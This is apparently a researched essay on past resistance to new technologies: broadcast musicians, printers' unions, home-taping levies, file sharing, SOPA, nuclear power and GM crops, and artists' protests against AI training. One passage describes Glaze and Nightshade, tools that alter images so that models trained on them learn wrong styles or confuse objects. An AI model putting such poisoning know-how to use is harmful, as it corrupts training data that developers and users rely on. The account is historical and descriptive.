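The union won concessions each time it relaxed the limits. In return for the extra hours of 1964, the BBC set up a training orchestra, which lasted until 1977. Later agreements guaranteed how much the BBC would spend on live musicians.

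Listeners who wanted pop music all day turned to pirate stations, which began broadcasting from ships in 1964 and ignored the limits on playing records. Parliament outlawed supplying them in 1967, and the BBC opened Radio 1 that September with only seven extra hours for records. BBC staff orchestras played their own versions of current hits, and disc jockeys talked to fill time. One benefit of the shortage was that the BBC invited bands, including the Beatles, to record sessions for its programmes.

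Record companies gradually concluded that radio play sold records, and by the 1970s BBC managers were complaining that they paid to advertise other people's goods. Commercial stations opened in 1973 with their own limits on playing records, and in February 1988, according to Hansard, most still could not play more than nine hours of PPL's records a day. Their trade association drew attention to the restrictions by challenging PPL's charges at a tribunal. The Monopolies and Mergers Commission then recommended abolishing needle time as anti-competitive, and the government accepted this on 7 December 1988. The same statement (Hansard, 1988) supported paying performers directly. Broadcasters still had to pay for records, but the union lost its influence over how many they played.

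Former union officials told Cloonan that needle time had created a lot of work, especially for session players. But he notes that nobody had properly studied whether playing records on the radio put musicians out of work, and that the union was mainly protecting orchestral players from the popularity of pop. It is safer to credit needle time with preserving jobs at the BBC than with protecting musicians as a whole.

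### The 1960 Hollywood strikes

American actors and writers wanted payment for the reuse of their own work, much as the Los Angeles musicians had. By the mid-1950s the Screen Actors Guild and the union for television and radio performers had both won residuals for repeats of television programmes. But according to SAG-AFTRA, the union formed when the two later merged, actors received nothing when the major studios licensed cinema films to television.

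The Writers Guild of America struck in January 1960. The actors followed on 7 March after 83% voted to strike, starting Hollywood's first double strike. The actors, whose union president was Ronald Reagan, had wanted residuals on films made since 1948. On 18 April they settled for residuals on films made from 1960 onwards and gave up their claim to earlier ones. In return, the studios paid a lump sum to start a pension and health plan. SAG-AFTRA gives the sum as $2.25 million, while National Geographic and The Conversation give $2.65 million.

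The writers were on strike for 21 weeks, until 12 June. Time reports that they won a pension fund, health insurance and 1.2% of the licence fee when a studio licensed a cinema film to television.

The actors' strike could stop the studios from making new films, but it could not take back the films they already had. Creators whose work AI companies have already copied are in a similar position. Residuals, unlike Petrillo's fund, went to the people who had made a particular film, so they did not help actors who lost work because a network showed an old film instead of a new programme.

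The Conversation reports that an overwhelming majority of the actors approved the deal, but that some older stars saw it as a betrayal. An actor whose best-known films were from the 1950s would get no residuals when a network showed them, while a newcomer would be paid for each of her future films that reached television.

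## Typesetters, home taping and file sharing, 1962 to 2012

Newspaper typesetters, like the musicians of the 1940s, could hurt their employers by refusing to work. The record companies and film studios that fought home copying had no similar way to pressure their opponents, including the millions of customers who already owned and liked the machines.

### The New York newspaper strike

Typesetters turned written copy into type. On a Linotype machine, an operator typed the words and the machine cast each line in hot metal. By the 1950s, punched paper tape produced elsewhere could run the machine instead. Photocomposition, or "cold type", then replaced the metal with photographic images of the letters, and computers took over much of the layout.

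New York's newspaper typesetters belonged to Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. *Working-Class New York* (Freeman, 2000) describes a union so strong that foremen belonged to it and publishers negotiated before bringing in any new equipment. Its members also had the right to reset type from outside shops. According to Vanity Fair's *The Long Goodbye* (2012), this resetting cost the publishers $1.2 million a year.

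On 8 December 1962 the New York typesetters' local struck four daily papers, and the publishers of four others locked out their staff. Bertram Powers, the local's president, had lowered his demand to a raise of $38 a week. The publishers offered $9.20 and wanted to set financial tables from news agency tape. The local could hold out because the union's members across the country voted, by 62,913 to 21,869, to give 3% of their earnings to the strike fund. The publishers' alliance broke first, when Dorothy Schiff reopened the New York Post on 4 March 1963.

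The strike ended after 114 days with a pay rise of $12.63 a week. The publishers could use the tape, but they could not lay anyone off because of it and had to share the savings. A few years later, according to TIME's *Newsmen v. Printers*, the Post gave up a typesetting computer because the union wanted half of the wages it would save.

Four of the city's seven main dailies had closed by 1967. The strike probably hastened the closures more than it caused them, since the Mirror was already losing money and television was taking advertising from the papers. But the strike did hurt them, and some journalists still blame Powers for the closures. The Herald Tribune came back with 92,000 fewer readers and a payroll $1.26 million higher.

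### Lifetime jobs for the printers of 1974

By 1974 the union had lost much of its power to stop a newspaper. When printers at the Daily News began a slowdown, managers brought the paper out without them. Helen Zalph, who worked at the paper, recalled in History Matters' *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft* that members of other unions crossed the picket lines and did some of the printers' work. She called the contract Powers then got "just kind of a miracle".

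The Daily News and the New York Times guaranteed lifetime jobs to their existing printers and regular substitutes. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* counts 1,785 of them, 810 at the Times. Each printer also got six months' paid leave, and those who agreed to retire got $2,500. In return, the eleven-year contract let the publishers automate as much as they liked, drop old work rules and leave vacancies unfilled. TIME's *New York Goes Modern* reports that union members approved it by 1,009 votes to 41.

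The publishers probably agreed partly because the Times still needed its printers. It ran 160 Linotypes and did not finish converting to cold type until July 1978. The guarantee would also become cheaper every year. Most of the printers who walked out of the Times in 1962 were in their forties, so by 1974 many were approaching retirement.

The agreement hurt people who might have become printers later, because publishers did not have to replace anyone who left and the union could no longer bring younger members into the composing rooms. By 1981, Zalph said, half as many printers were doing almost double the work. The American musicians' trust fund had at least paid some people who never made a record, whereas the printers' guarantee covered only people already on the list. The national union survived only by merging with the much larger communications workers' union.

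### Wapping

British print unions had even more control. At the national newspapers they decided who filled vacancies outside journalism and how many people worked each shift. *Fatally Divided*, Blissett's study based on interviews with print union officers, describes an earlier chance to trade some of this control for job security. SOGAT, the larger of the two main print unions, had adopted a policy of accepting more flexible work in return for job guarantees, but its production workers on the London papers refused to apply it. They had won a year-long dispute at Times Newspapers in 1979, which probably made a compromise look unnecessary.

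In 1985 Rupert Murdoch's company, News International, was equipping a plant at Wapping in east London. It told the unions that the plant was for a new paper, and secretly negotiated with the electricians' union for an alternative workforce. That September someone smuggled out a trial copy of The Sun printed there. One group of Sun and News of the World printers rejected a 24-hour strike by 520 votes to 306. Some did not trust the colleagues who had supplied the evidence, and others doubted that the national union would support them.

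Blissett argues that this was when the unions lost. Murdoch had stretched his finances to buy the film studio Twentieth Century Fox, and managers told Blissett that a strike then would have won places at Wapping for existing staff and continued union recognition. These are recollections from years later, and several historians think the unions could not have won whatever they did. Blissett accepts that many jobs would have gone. But Murdoch's Australian company introduced the same kind of technology by agreement with a union, and paid large sums to printers who left voluntarily.

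When the strike began on 24 January 1986, News International could already print without the strikers. It dismissed all 5,500 the next day, on legal advice that it would owe no redundancy pay if it dismissed everyone. Lorries carried the papers, so the rail unions' promise of help was useless, and the police kept the roads open. The print union SOGAT asked its members at newspaper wholesalers to refuse the titles. This worked in London, Liverpool and Glasgow but was unlawful under recent legislation, and a court fined the union £25,000 and seized its assets. According to the TUC's *The Wapping Dispute*, 670 printers at the new plant did work that had taken 6,800 in Fleet Street, the old centre of the newspaper trade.

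In the summer of 1986 the strikers twice voted down Murdoch's offers of redundancy payments, because the offers would not have given them their jobs back or fully recognised their unions. The unions gave up in February 1987, after 54 weeks, and the dismissed members could then apply for compensation.

The New York printers had agreed to a deal while the Times still depended on them. At Wapping, the company already had its replacement plant running and needed only an end to the picketing. Creators negotiating AI licensing deals face a similar problem of timing.

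In New York, few people entered the trade. In Britain, most national newspaper publishers soon stopped recognising the print unions, so newcomers lacked the pay and protection that union contracts had given their predecessors. The old system had also excluded people, because only union members could apply for jobs.

### Germany's levy on tape recorders

A newspaper publisher who broke an agreement was easy to find, but nobody could watch what people copied on tape recorders at home. In a chapter of Sherman and Wiseman's *Copyright and the Challenge of the New* (2012), the legal scholar Bernt Hugenholtz describes how Germany dealt with this problem.

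Tape recorders reached German consumers around 1950, and manufacturers advertised them as a way to record favourite tunes from the radio. GEMA, the society that collects royalties for composers and music publishers, proposed that every owner should buy a licence. Amateur recording clubs and the electronics industry objected, and critics pointed out that enforcement would mean monitoring people's homes. Two manufacturers agreed to pay GEMA 1% of each machine's production value. Others, including Grundig, refused, and GEMA sued them.

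The law of 1901 allowed copying for personal use, so Grundig seemed to have a good defence. In 1955 the Federal Supreme Court rejected it. The judges reasoned that legislators had been thinking mainly of poor musicians copying sheet music by hand. They said a tape recorder made near-perfect copies that could replace a record, and that composers deserved payment for any use of their work, even at home. But the court required Grundig only to warn its customers not to infringe copyright.

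The victory brought in little money. By the mid-1960s Germans had bought about three million tape recorders, but only around 5,000 owners, or one in 600, had taken GEMA's licence, which cost 10 and later 12 marks a year. GEMA then asked the court to make manufacturers collect buyers' names. In 1964 the judges refused, citing the constitutional protection of the home, and suggested that manufacturers might instead make a single payment for each machine.

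West Germany's Copyright Act of 1965 made it legal to tape music at home. In return, manufacturers and importers of tape recorders paid a levy of up to 5% of the factory price, which they passed on to buyers. Rights holders gave up a right to control private copying that they had never been able to enforce. The levy raised about four million marks in its first year and six times as much by 1978. Buyers who never copied music paid it too, and one manufacturer complained about this to the Constitutional Court without success.

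The Act covered any equipment suitable for copying, so the levy could extend to new devices. It now applies to PCs, smartphones and tablets, according to *General Questions* from ZPÜ, the agency that collects it. Most other countries in the European Union adopted levies too, and their combined income peaked at more than €500 million a year in 2004.

### "Home Taping Is Killing Music"

In 1981 the British record companies' trade association launched a campaign to discourage home taping. Its slogan, "Home Taping Is Killing Music", appeared beneath a cassette drawn as a skull above crossbones. Taping records without permission was already illegal, but people were used to making tapes for friends, and many found the slogan funny. The American punk band Dead Kennedys released a cassette with one side blank and invited buyers to use it for taping.

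The industry also wanted a levy, which an official committee had recommended in 1977. The government accepted the idea in 1986, but Hugenholtz reports that ministers dropped it under pressure from tape manufacturers and consumer groups. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to hold the electronics company Amstrad responsible for copies that people made on its tape recorders. The record companies had a law on their side, but could not enforce it against households or get the manufacturers to pay.

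### The Betamax ruling

In 1976 Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax video recorder, which let Americans record television programmes at home. They argued that Sony was responsible for its customers' copying. An appeal court agreed in 1981, and electronics companies and retailers responded by organising consumers to lobby for a right to record. The studios asked Congress for a levy on machines and blank tapes, but never got one.

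The Supreme Court decided for Sony by five votes to four in January 1984. Most owners used the machine for "time-shifting", recording a programme to watch once at a more convenient time. The majority considered this fair use, partly because the studios had not shown that it harmed them. Some copyright owners did not object, including Fred Rogers, who made a well-known children's programme and had testified that he was happy for families to record it. The Court concluded that a company could sell a copying machine capable of substantial non-infringing uses, even though some buyers would use it to infringe copyright.

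By then millions of homes had a video recorder. One more vote for the studios would have put the law in conflict with those households, and Hugenholtz thinks Congress might well have responded with a German-style levy. Losing turned out well for the studios, which were earning more from video cassettes than from cinemas before the end of the 1980s.

### The American levy of 1992

Digital audio tape, or DAT, alarmed the record companies because a digital copy of a copy sounds as good as the original. After they negotiated with the electronics industry, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in October 1992. The act required manufacturers to build in a system that blocked copies of copies, and it barred copyright suits against consumers for using the machines to record music noncommercially.

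According to *Royalties Established Under "Audio Home Recording Act" of 1992*, manufacturers and importers owed 2% of the price they charged for each digital recorder, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8, or $12 for a unit containing more than one recorder. The rate for blank media was 3%. The royalty was therefore $8 on a $600 recorder, because of the maximum, and 15 cents on a $5 blank tape.

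The Act divided the money into fixed shares. Record companies received about 38%, featured performers about 26%, and songwriters and music publishers about 17% each. Session musicians and backing singers shared less than 3%.

DAT never became popular with consumers, and people started copying music on computers instead. In 1998 the record industry's trade association, the RIAA, sued the maker of the Rio, a portable player that copied MP3 files from a PC. The next year a federal appeal court ruled for the manufacturer in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc* (Judge O'Scannlain, 1999). The Act covered devices that could copy a "digital music recording", which it defined to exclude any object that also held computer programs. A hard drive holds programs, so a player that copied only from a hard drive was outside the Act. The makers of computers and of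 the most popular music players of the next decade therefore paid nothing under it. Germany's legislators, by contrast, had written a broad rule about copying equipment.

### Napster and the lawsuits against listeners

Napster, a program released in 1999 by the student Shawn Fanning, let people copy music from one another's computers. Each user's program sent a list of that person's songs to Napster's central index. Someone searching for a song used the index to find a user who had it, then copied the file directly from that user's computer. Within two years Napster had more than 20 million users.

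The record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and in July 2000 a judge in San Francisco ordered it to stop the copying of their music. The appeal court suspended the order, then upheld most of it in February 2001. The Betamax ruling did not protect Napster, because the company knew about specific infringing files and could block them through its index. The Audio Home Recording Act did not help either, because the reasoning that had freed the Rio from the levy also put music copied on a computer outside the Act's protection for consumers. Napster shut down its service in July 2001 after failing to filter out all the songs it had to block.

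Napster's users moved to programs such as Kazaa, which had no central index for a court to close. In September 2003 the record companies began suing listeners, starting with 261 people. One was a 12-year-old girl in New York, whose mother settled for $2,000. By the time the companies announced an end to the mass lawsuits in 2008, they had taken action against about 35,000 people. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. A jury ordered Jammie Thomas, a Minnesota woman who fought her case, to pay $1.92 million over 24 songs, though an appeal court later set the sum at $222,000.

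The legal claims were mostly sound, but the lawsuits made wealthy companies look like bullies and did not end file sharing. Some musicians had joined the fight. Metallica had given Napster the names of more than 300,000 users it wanted removed, and many fans turned against the band. Paid services, beginning with Apple's iTunes store in 2003, did more to draw listeners back.

### SOPA and PIPA

In 2011 film and music companies asked Congress for help against foreign websites that offered pirated copies. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate would have let courts order American payment firms and advertising networks to stop dealing with those sites, and American search engines to remove links to them. As first drafted, the bills also required internet providers to block the sites' addresses.

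The bills had sponsors from both parties. Their supporters included the big studios, the record labels, and the unions for actors and musicians. Internet companies and civil liberties groups opposed the bills, saying they would lead to censorship and make ordinary websites responsible for policing their users. Few opponents defended piracy. Their argument concerned sites that people used every day, so it appealed to many who had never downloaded a pirated film.

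On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia's volunteer editors replaced its English pages for 24 hours with a message protesting two anti-piracy bills, SOPA in the House and PIPA in the Senate. Reddit also closed for part of the day, and Google covered its logo with a black bar and linked to a petition that gathered about seven million signatures. Around eight million people used Wikipedia's page to look up their representatives. Several senators who had sponsored PIPA withdrew their support that day. On 20 January the Senate's leaders postponed a vote planned for the following week, and the House sponsor put SOPA on hold. Neither bill reached a floor vote.

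The size of the protest was only one reason it succeeded. Google and other companies had money and lobbyists in Washington, and the White House had already objected to blocking internet addresses. The companies could also show their users a message while senators were deciding how to vote. The film studios had spent years building support in Congress but had no comparable way to reach the public.

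## Nuclear power and genetically modified crops, 1975 to 2004

The campaign against SOPA succeeded partly because it defended websites that people already used. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops had a harder task, because they wanted to stop technologies that governments and large companies were promoting. They stopped or restricted these technologies in some countries but achieved almost nothing in others, despite using the same arguments and similar tactics. Since the technology was also much the same everywhere, researchers can look for explanations in the differences between countries.

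### Four states and their reactors

After oil prices rose steeply in 1973 and 1974, Western European governments planned to build reactors quickly. In 1973 the European Economic Community projected that its members would have 160,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 1985. By 1979 it expected only 71,000, according to "The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe," an article in *Resources* by the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin. The difference equals about 89 large reactors.

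In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986), the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt tried to explain why some governments retreated further than others. He rated France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany on how open each state was to new demands and how able it was to carry out its policies. Openness depended on how many parties and factions competed for votes, how independent the legislature was, how easily new groups could reach ministries, and whether politicians had ways to build new demands into a compromise. The ability to carry out policy depended on how centralised the state was, how far it controlled industry and finance, and how little the courts could interfere.

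| Country | Open to new demands? | Able to carry out policy? | Reactor building |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Yes | Went ahead almost as planned |
| Sweden | Yes | Yes | Stopped at twelve reactors after a 1980 referendum |
| United States | Yes | No | Utilities cancelled more than half the capacity they had ordered |
| West Germany | No | No | No new construction licences from July 1977 to July 1982 |

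Campaigners mostly worked through parties, public hearings and referendums where the state was open, while more of them occupied building sites and fought the police where it was closed. Kitschelt noted that the student movements of the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany, which suggests that the tactics were shaped by the state and not by anything particular to nuclear power. A state with little power to carry out policy could fail to build its reactors, but it was also unlikely to adopt the campaigners' alternative. Only Sweden was both open and able to change course deliberately.

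### Courts, delay and cost

French campaigners lost despite considerable effort. As many as 60,000 people marched in July 1977 against a reactor at Creys-Malville, but the protest turned violent and the movement never fully recovered. Boyle (1998), in *Political Frames and Legal Activity*, compared the same four countries and found that French opponents also went to court often.

The difference was that West German judges could rule on whether a reactor was safe enough, while French courts mostly considered whether officials had followed the right procedure. Kolb (2006), in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, describes how West Germany's parliament amended its atomic law in 1976 to require every precaution that current science and technology made necessary. That standard was imprecise, so judges had to decide whether a reactor met it. France had no atomic energy law,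 and opponents who challenged more than 14 planned plants there between 1975 and 1981 nearly always lost.

German courts suspended work at several sites in 1977 but rarely stopped a reactor for good. Kitschelt pointed out that no appeal court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a licence. The lawsuits hurt utilities by delaying construction. A utility that has borrowed $1 billion at 10% owes roughly another $100 million in interest for each extra year of building, and the reactor earns nothing until it runs. One German estimate that Kolb cites put the cost of nuclear electricity at 14.7 pfennigs per kilowatt-hour, compared with 6.1 if court orders and changing safety rules had not held up construction.

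Delay also gave utilities time to discover that they did not need the plants. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after 1973 than they had forecast. American utilities spent more than $15 billion on 134 reactors that they eventually cancelled, including every one they had ordered after 1973. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that protest rose after American utilities gave up reactors, because success encouraged campaigners to continue.

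Some historians conclude that economics, not protest, ended reactor building in America. Kolb replies that protest helped make reactors uneconomic. Both are probably right, though nobody can say precisely how much each factor contributed. France faced the same oil shock and a large protest movement, but its state-owned electricity company kept building reactors. Cost was more likely to stop reactors where private companies had to raise the money and campaigners had ways to delay construction.

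### What accidents did

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. German officials were then reviewing a plan for a plant at Gorleben to reprocess and store nuclear waste. More than 50,000 people demonstrated against it, and the state's prime minister said he could not proceed against such opposition. In Sweden, the accident turned the public against nuclear power, and the Social Democrats called a referendum on it to keep the issue out of a general election.

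French opinion hardly changed after the accident. Over 75% of people polled thought that a similar accident could happen in France and that the public would not hear the truth about it. Yet 45% wanted the nuclear programme to continue and 37% did not, a slightly better result for the government than before. Nelkin attributes this to how few people expected to influence the policy.

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 allows a better comparison, because the radioactive cloud drifted over much of Europe at once. In *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, Koopmans and Duyvendak counted protests reported in national newspapers in four countries. Protest surged in West Germany, rose modestly in Switzerland and barely changed in France or the Netherlands. On the German side of a bridge over the Rhine, officials forbade children to play on the grass and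 lettuces stayed in the fields, while officials on the French side declared similar lettuces harmless.

German anti-nuclear campaigners were already organised when the Chernobyl accident happened in April 1986. Less than a month earlier, 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, which the main opposition party also opposed. In the Netherlands, the government was facing an election and quickly postponed its decision on new reactors, and only a few dozen people came to the rallies that followed. The accident therefore helped a movement that already had an organisation, allies and a specific project to fight, but did little to create one elsewhere.

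### Does opportunity explain too much?

Kitschelt's account is a version of the political opportunity theory of protest, and it fits his four cases well. But four cases are few, and he knew how they had turned out. "Opportunity" can also cover so much that the theory cannot be proved wrong. A researcher who counts institutions, friendly parties, divided ministers and close elections will find some opportunity behind almost any success. Kolb thinks this has made the term nearly meaningless. *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990), a comparison of the American, French and German movements, also found the concept too simple to explain the variety of campaigners and tactics.

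Kriesi, in *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*, tried to repair the theory by separating permanent institutions from whoever holds power at the time. He also noticed that the features that open a state to outsiders, such as federalism, strong courts and referendums, make it harder for the state to get things done. On this view, a country cannot easily be both open and strong, though Kitschelt had classified Sweden as both. Kriesi expected campaigners in states with dispersed power to be better at blocking a policy than at winning a new one.

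Kolb tested the theory on 18 countries. For each country he counted the reactors planned before Chernobyl and calculated the share that protest had prevented, so a country that intended to have 20 and lost five would score 25%. Openness made no significant difference across all 18, but it did matter after he removed Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where campaigners were trying to keep nuclear power out altogether. Those governments had spent little on it, so they could give it up cheaply even though their institutions were not especially open.

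Disagreement among politicians was the most reliable predictor of a protest movement's success. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.47% to 49.53% against starting up a finished reactor at Zwentendorf, and Kolb thinks the vote would have gone the other way if leaders of the main conservative party had not argued for a "no". The size of the protest movement had no significant effect by itself. Kolb had to judge how many reactors each country would have built without protest, and several of his explanations overlap, so his ranking of them is less certain than his finding that strong movements often lost.

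It is harder to tell whether public opinion shaped nuclear policy or followed it. Koopmans and Duyvendak argued that people turned against nuclear power mainly where campaigners were already winning, and accepted it where campaigners seemed unable to stop it. France had a small anti-nuclear majority in 1978 and a small pro-nuclear one in 1987. But in Italy the change in opinion probably came first, since the country closed its plants only after Chernobyl and a referendum in November 1987. Kolb reports that Denmark's prime minister also put nuclear plans aside after learning from polls in 1976 that the public was hostile.

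### BSE and the arrival of modified soya

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by adding a gene from another species. The American company Monsanto developed a soybean that survived the company's own weedkiller. This made weeding cheaper for farmers, but shoppers could see no difference in the food.

On 20 March 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, British ministers announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Two weeks later the European Union approved Monsanto's genetically modified soybean. Campaigners could now ask why anyone should trust officials who vouched for a new food, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. The first large shipments of the soybeans arrived that autumn. American exporters had mixed modified beans with ordinary ones,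 and soya was an ingredient in many processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid the modified kind.

Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain. BSE cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain had by far the most cases and the lowest opposition of the three. British shoppers also kept buying a clearly labelled GM tomato purée, which was cheaper than its rivals, for about two years after the BSE announcement. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of BSE, because the cloning of Dolly the sheep was revealed in February 1997 and newspaper coverage became more hostile during the same period.

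### The weak point in the supply chain

In *Fighting "frankenfoods"* (2004), Schurman argues that the structure of the food industry was a main reason the European movement succeeded. Researchers had mostly studied how open governments were to protest, and she applied the same approach to companies.

Monsanto sold seed to farmers, whose soya passed through grain traders, processors and food manufacturers before reaching supermarkets. Shoppers never bought anything from Monsanto, so it had little to fear from them. Supermarkets were more exposed because they competed with one another for customers, put their own names on many products and had just seen a food scare hurt beef sales. They also gained almost nothing from modified soya, since most of the benefit went to the seed company and the farmer.

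A supermarket could give up GM ingredients at little cost, and once one chain had done so, its rivals risked looking careless. In March 1998 the British frozen-food chain Iceland announced it would remove them from its own-brand products. By spring 1999 all the main British supermarkets had promised to do the same, and large manufacturers followed. Processors and traders then had to find unmodified supplies or lose the business. Small groups of protesters could bring this about because they only had to worry a few retailers.

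The backlash affected biotechnology companies too. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, describe how some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture, concentrated on a few crops or sold their agricultural divisions. *From Streets to Suites*, a study of German drug firms, found that protest weakened managers who favoured biotechnology and divided them from their colleagues, though not all firms reacted the same way.

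### How five governments stopped approvals

A company that wanted to sell a new GM crop in the EU applied to one national authority. If another country objected, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a decision and national governments voted on it. Approval needed 62 of the 87 votes, which the EU distributed roughly by population.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Together they held 30 votes, so the other countries could cast at most 57. Green parties, which opposed GM crops, had recently entered several European governments.

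The Commission could still have approved crops by itself when governments failed to reach a decision. It had approved a modified maize this way in January 1997, although most governments objected. Austria and Luxembourg responded by banning the maize. After 1999 the Commission chose not to use this power. No law imposed the halt. People usually date it from October 1998, when the EU approved the last GM crop before the halt, to May 2004.

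American regulators decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods like any others, without special labels. In 2000, campaigners found that taco shells contained GM maize approved only for animals, and manufacturers had to recall hundreds of products. Even so, by 2004 farmers were planting modified soybeans on about 85% of the country's soybean land.

Even so, American campaigns worked where buyers had power over growers. McDonald's stopped buying modified potatoes, and Monsanto withdrew them in 2001. In 2004 Monsanto shelved its modified wheat, largely because farmers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. These cases support Schurman's argument, since the United States accepted modified soya but rejected crops whose buyers could easily refuse them.

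### The trade dispute and the price of the halt

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes between governments. The EU denied that any halt existed. In September 2006 a WTO panel found that a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003 had caused undue delay, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*. According to InforMEA's summary, the panel found that the five governments, the Commission or both had prevented approvals. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe.

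By then the halt was over. The Commission had approved a modified sweetcorn in May 2004, after governments again failed to agree, and the EU had introduced the stricter labelling rules. CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's de-facto GM moratorium* reports that the EU had decided on ten applications since the complaint.

American industry groups estimated the cost to exporters at about $300 million a year. That was a serious loss for maize growers but less than 1% of American farm exports. The halt applied only to new crops, so European farmers kept feeding their animals imported modified soya. The effect on poorer countries is harder to estimate. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States argued that Europe's example had led some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. In 2002 Zambia refused modified maize as food aid during a severe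 shortage, partly out of concern for its exports to Europe.

The halt on approvals lasted less than six years, but the rejection of GM food lasted much longer. Lieberman and Zito, in *Contested Frames*, report that the WTO panel imposed no sanctions and that GM foods were still scarce in European shops four years later. In 2018 European farmers grew about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. *Consumer Activism, EU Institutions and Global Markets* had predicted that changes in world farming would make the campaigners' success harder to sustain. The prediction may prove right about animal feed, but supermarkets had no reason to bring back an ingredient their customers disliked.

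### Advantages that creators may lack

European shoppers could refuse GM food with almost no sacrifice. Margarine made without modified soya tasted the same and cost about the same, and supermarkets found the new suppliers. By contrast, people who refuse to use generative AI give up a tool that may be free and useful, and a publisher that refuses AI illustrations usually has to pay an artist more. People also need to know what is in a product to refuse it, and they often cannot tell whether AI made a picture or a song.

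Opponents of nuclear power could not organise a consumer boycott either, because households could not choose which power station supplied them. They could occupy building sites instead, and projects lost money whenever work stopped. The nearest equivalent for AI is the data centre, which many local campaigners already oppose for reasons that have little to do with art.

Both movements also warned of a danger to everyone, since anyone could be exposed to radiation or eat modified soya. Creators' main complaints about AI concern the income and rights of a fairly small group. Their objection to the imitation of voices and faces comes closest to a warning about a shared risk, because someone could fake a recording of anybody.

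Schurman's account suggests that creators might have some leverage over companies that need the public's trust and gain little from AI, as the supermarkets gained little from modified soya. A concert hall or a literary magazine might fit that description, but a film studio hoping to cut its wage bill would not.

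## Artists' protests and lawsuits over AI training, 2022 to 2026

Campaigners against GM food could put pressure on supermarkets, which lost little by giving up modified soya. Illustrators have had to look for a similarly vulnerable target, because many of them are freelancers who sell to a series of clients and cannot strike without a single employer. Since 2022 they have mostly protested on the websites where they show their work, and a few have sued.

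### The ArtStation protest and the boycotts

ArtStation is a portfolio website where game and film studios look for artists. In December 2022, after AI-generated pictures appeared on its front page, members began posting the same image, the letters "AI" crossed out in red, until it covered much of the page. The company deleted some of the protest images and declined to ban AI pictures, but it let artists tag their work "NoAI" to ask developers not to train on it.

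ArtStation's opt-out tag was a small gain. It works only if developers obey it, and the makers of Stable Diffusion had released their image generator four months earlier, so they already had copies of the images. The protesters also had little leverage because, although ArtStation needed its members, any illustrator who took down a portfolio risked losing work to those who stayed.

Some artists have moved to other platforms. When Meta said in 2024 that it would train its models on public Instagram posts, artists joined Cara, a portfolio app that bans AI images. Cara grew from about 40,000 users to 650,000 in a week that June. Instagram had around two billion users, so Meta lost very little.

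Boycott threats have worked better against companies whose customers care who drew the pictures. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, told its artists in December 2023 not to use generative AI in finished products. A few weeks later, fans spotted signs of AI in one of its advertisements. The company denied that AI had been used, then admitted it and apologised. Coca-Cola, whose customers have no particular interest in illustration, released an AI-generated Christmas advertisement in 2024 and another in 2025, even though the first was widely mocked. This fits Schurman's account of the supermarkets, which gave way because they feared losing customers.

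### Glaze and Nightshade

Computer scientists at the University of Chicago offered artists two tools for resisting AI training without anyone else's cooperation. Glaze, released in 2023 to protect an artist's style, changes a picture in ways that people barely notice, so that a model trained on it learns to imitate the wrong style. Nightshade, released in January 2024, is more aggressive. If developers train on enough pictures treated with it, their model starts to confuse one kind of object with another. The team hoped this would make it cheaper for companies to buy licences than to take pictures without asking.

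Neither tool can protect pictures that developers have already copied, and other researchers have found ways to undo much of the protection. Nightshade also has the free-rider problem that Mancur Olson described. Each artist who uses it spends time and accepts slightly altered pictures, while any deterrent effect benefits every artist, including those who do nothing. Jiang and colleagues note that researchers know little about how artists use such tools.

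### Labels for human work

If buyers prefer human work, a label could help them find it. In 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books as "Human Authored". An author registers a title, declares that a person wrote it, and may then print the Guild's logo on the book. Minor uses of AI, such as checking spelling, are allowed.

The scheme relies mainly on authors' honesty. A laboratory can test soya for modified DNA, but software meant to detect AI text or pictures sometimes flags human work and sometimes misses AI work. Several artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues feared false accusations. Still, some buyers look for human work. One illustrator said the spread of AI pictures had brought in more customers, and another artist said most conventions ban AI work from their artists' sales areas.

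### Who refuses, and for how long

Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional artists between October 2025 and January 2026. Ninety-nine per cent disliked generative AI, 92% of them strongly, which partly reflects how the researchers recruited them. Thirty-five came through a convention and trusted contacts. The other 343 answered invitations on social media and had to show a portfolio or similar proof that they were professionals. Of the 372 who said where they lived, 218 were in the United States.

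The answers about workplaces are less likely to reflect this bias, because they varied widely. About a third of the artists said their bosses or clients encouraged AI, about a third said they discouraged it, and 32% reported neither. Encouragement came mostly from formal employers. One artist's former boss had said employees needed to "embrace" AI if they wanted a future in the company. Freelancers' clients more often discouraged it, because they worried about copyright, quality and their own reputations. A third of respondents said clients or employers now expected work faster.

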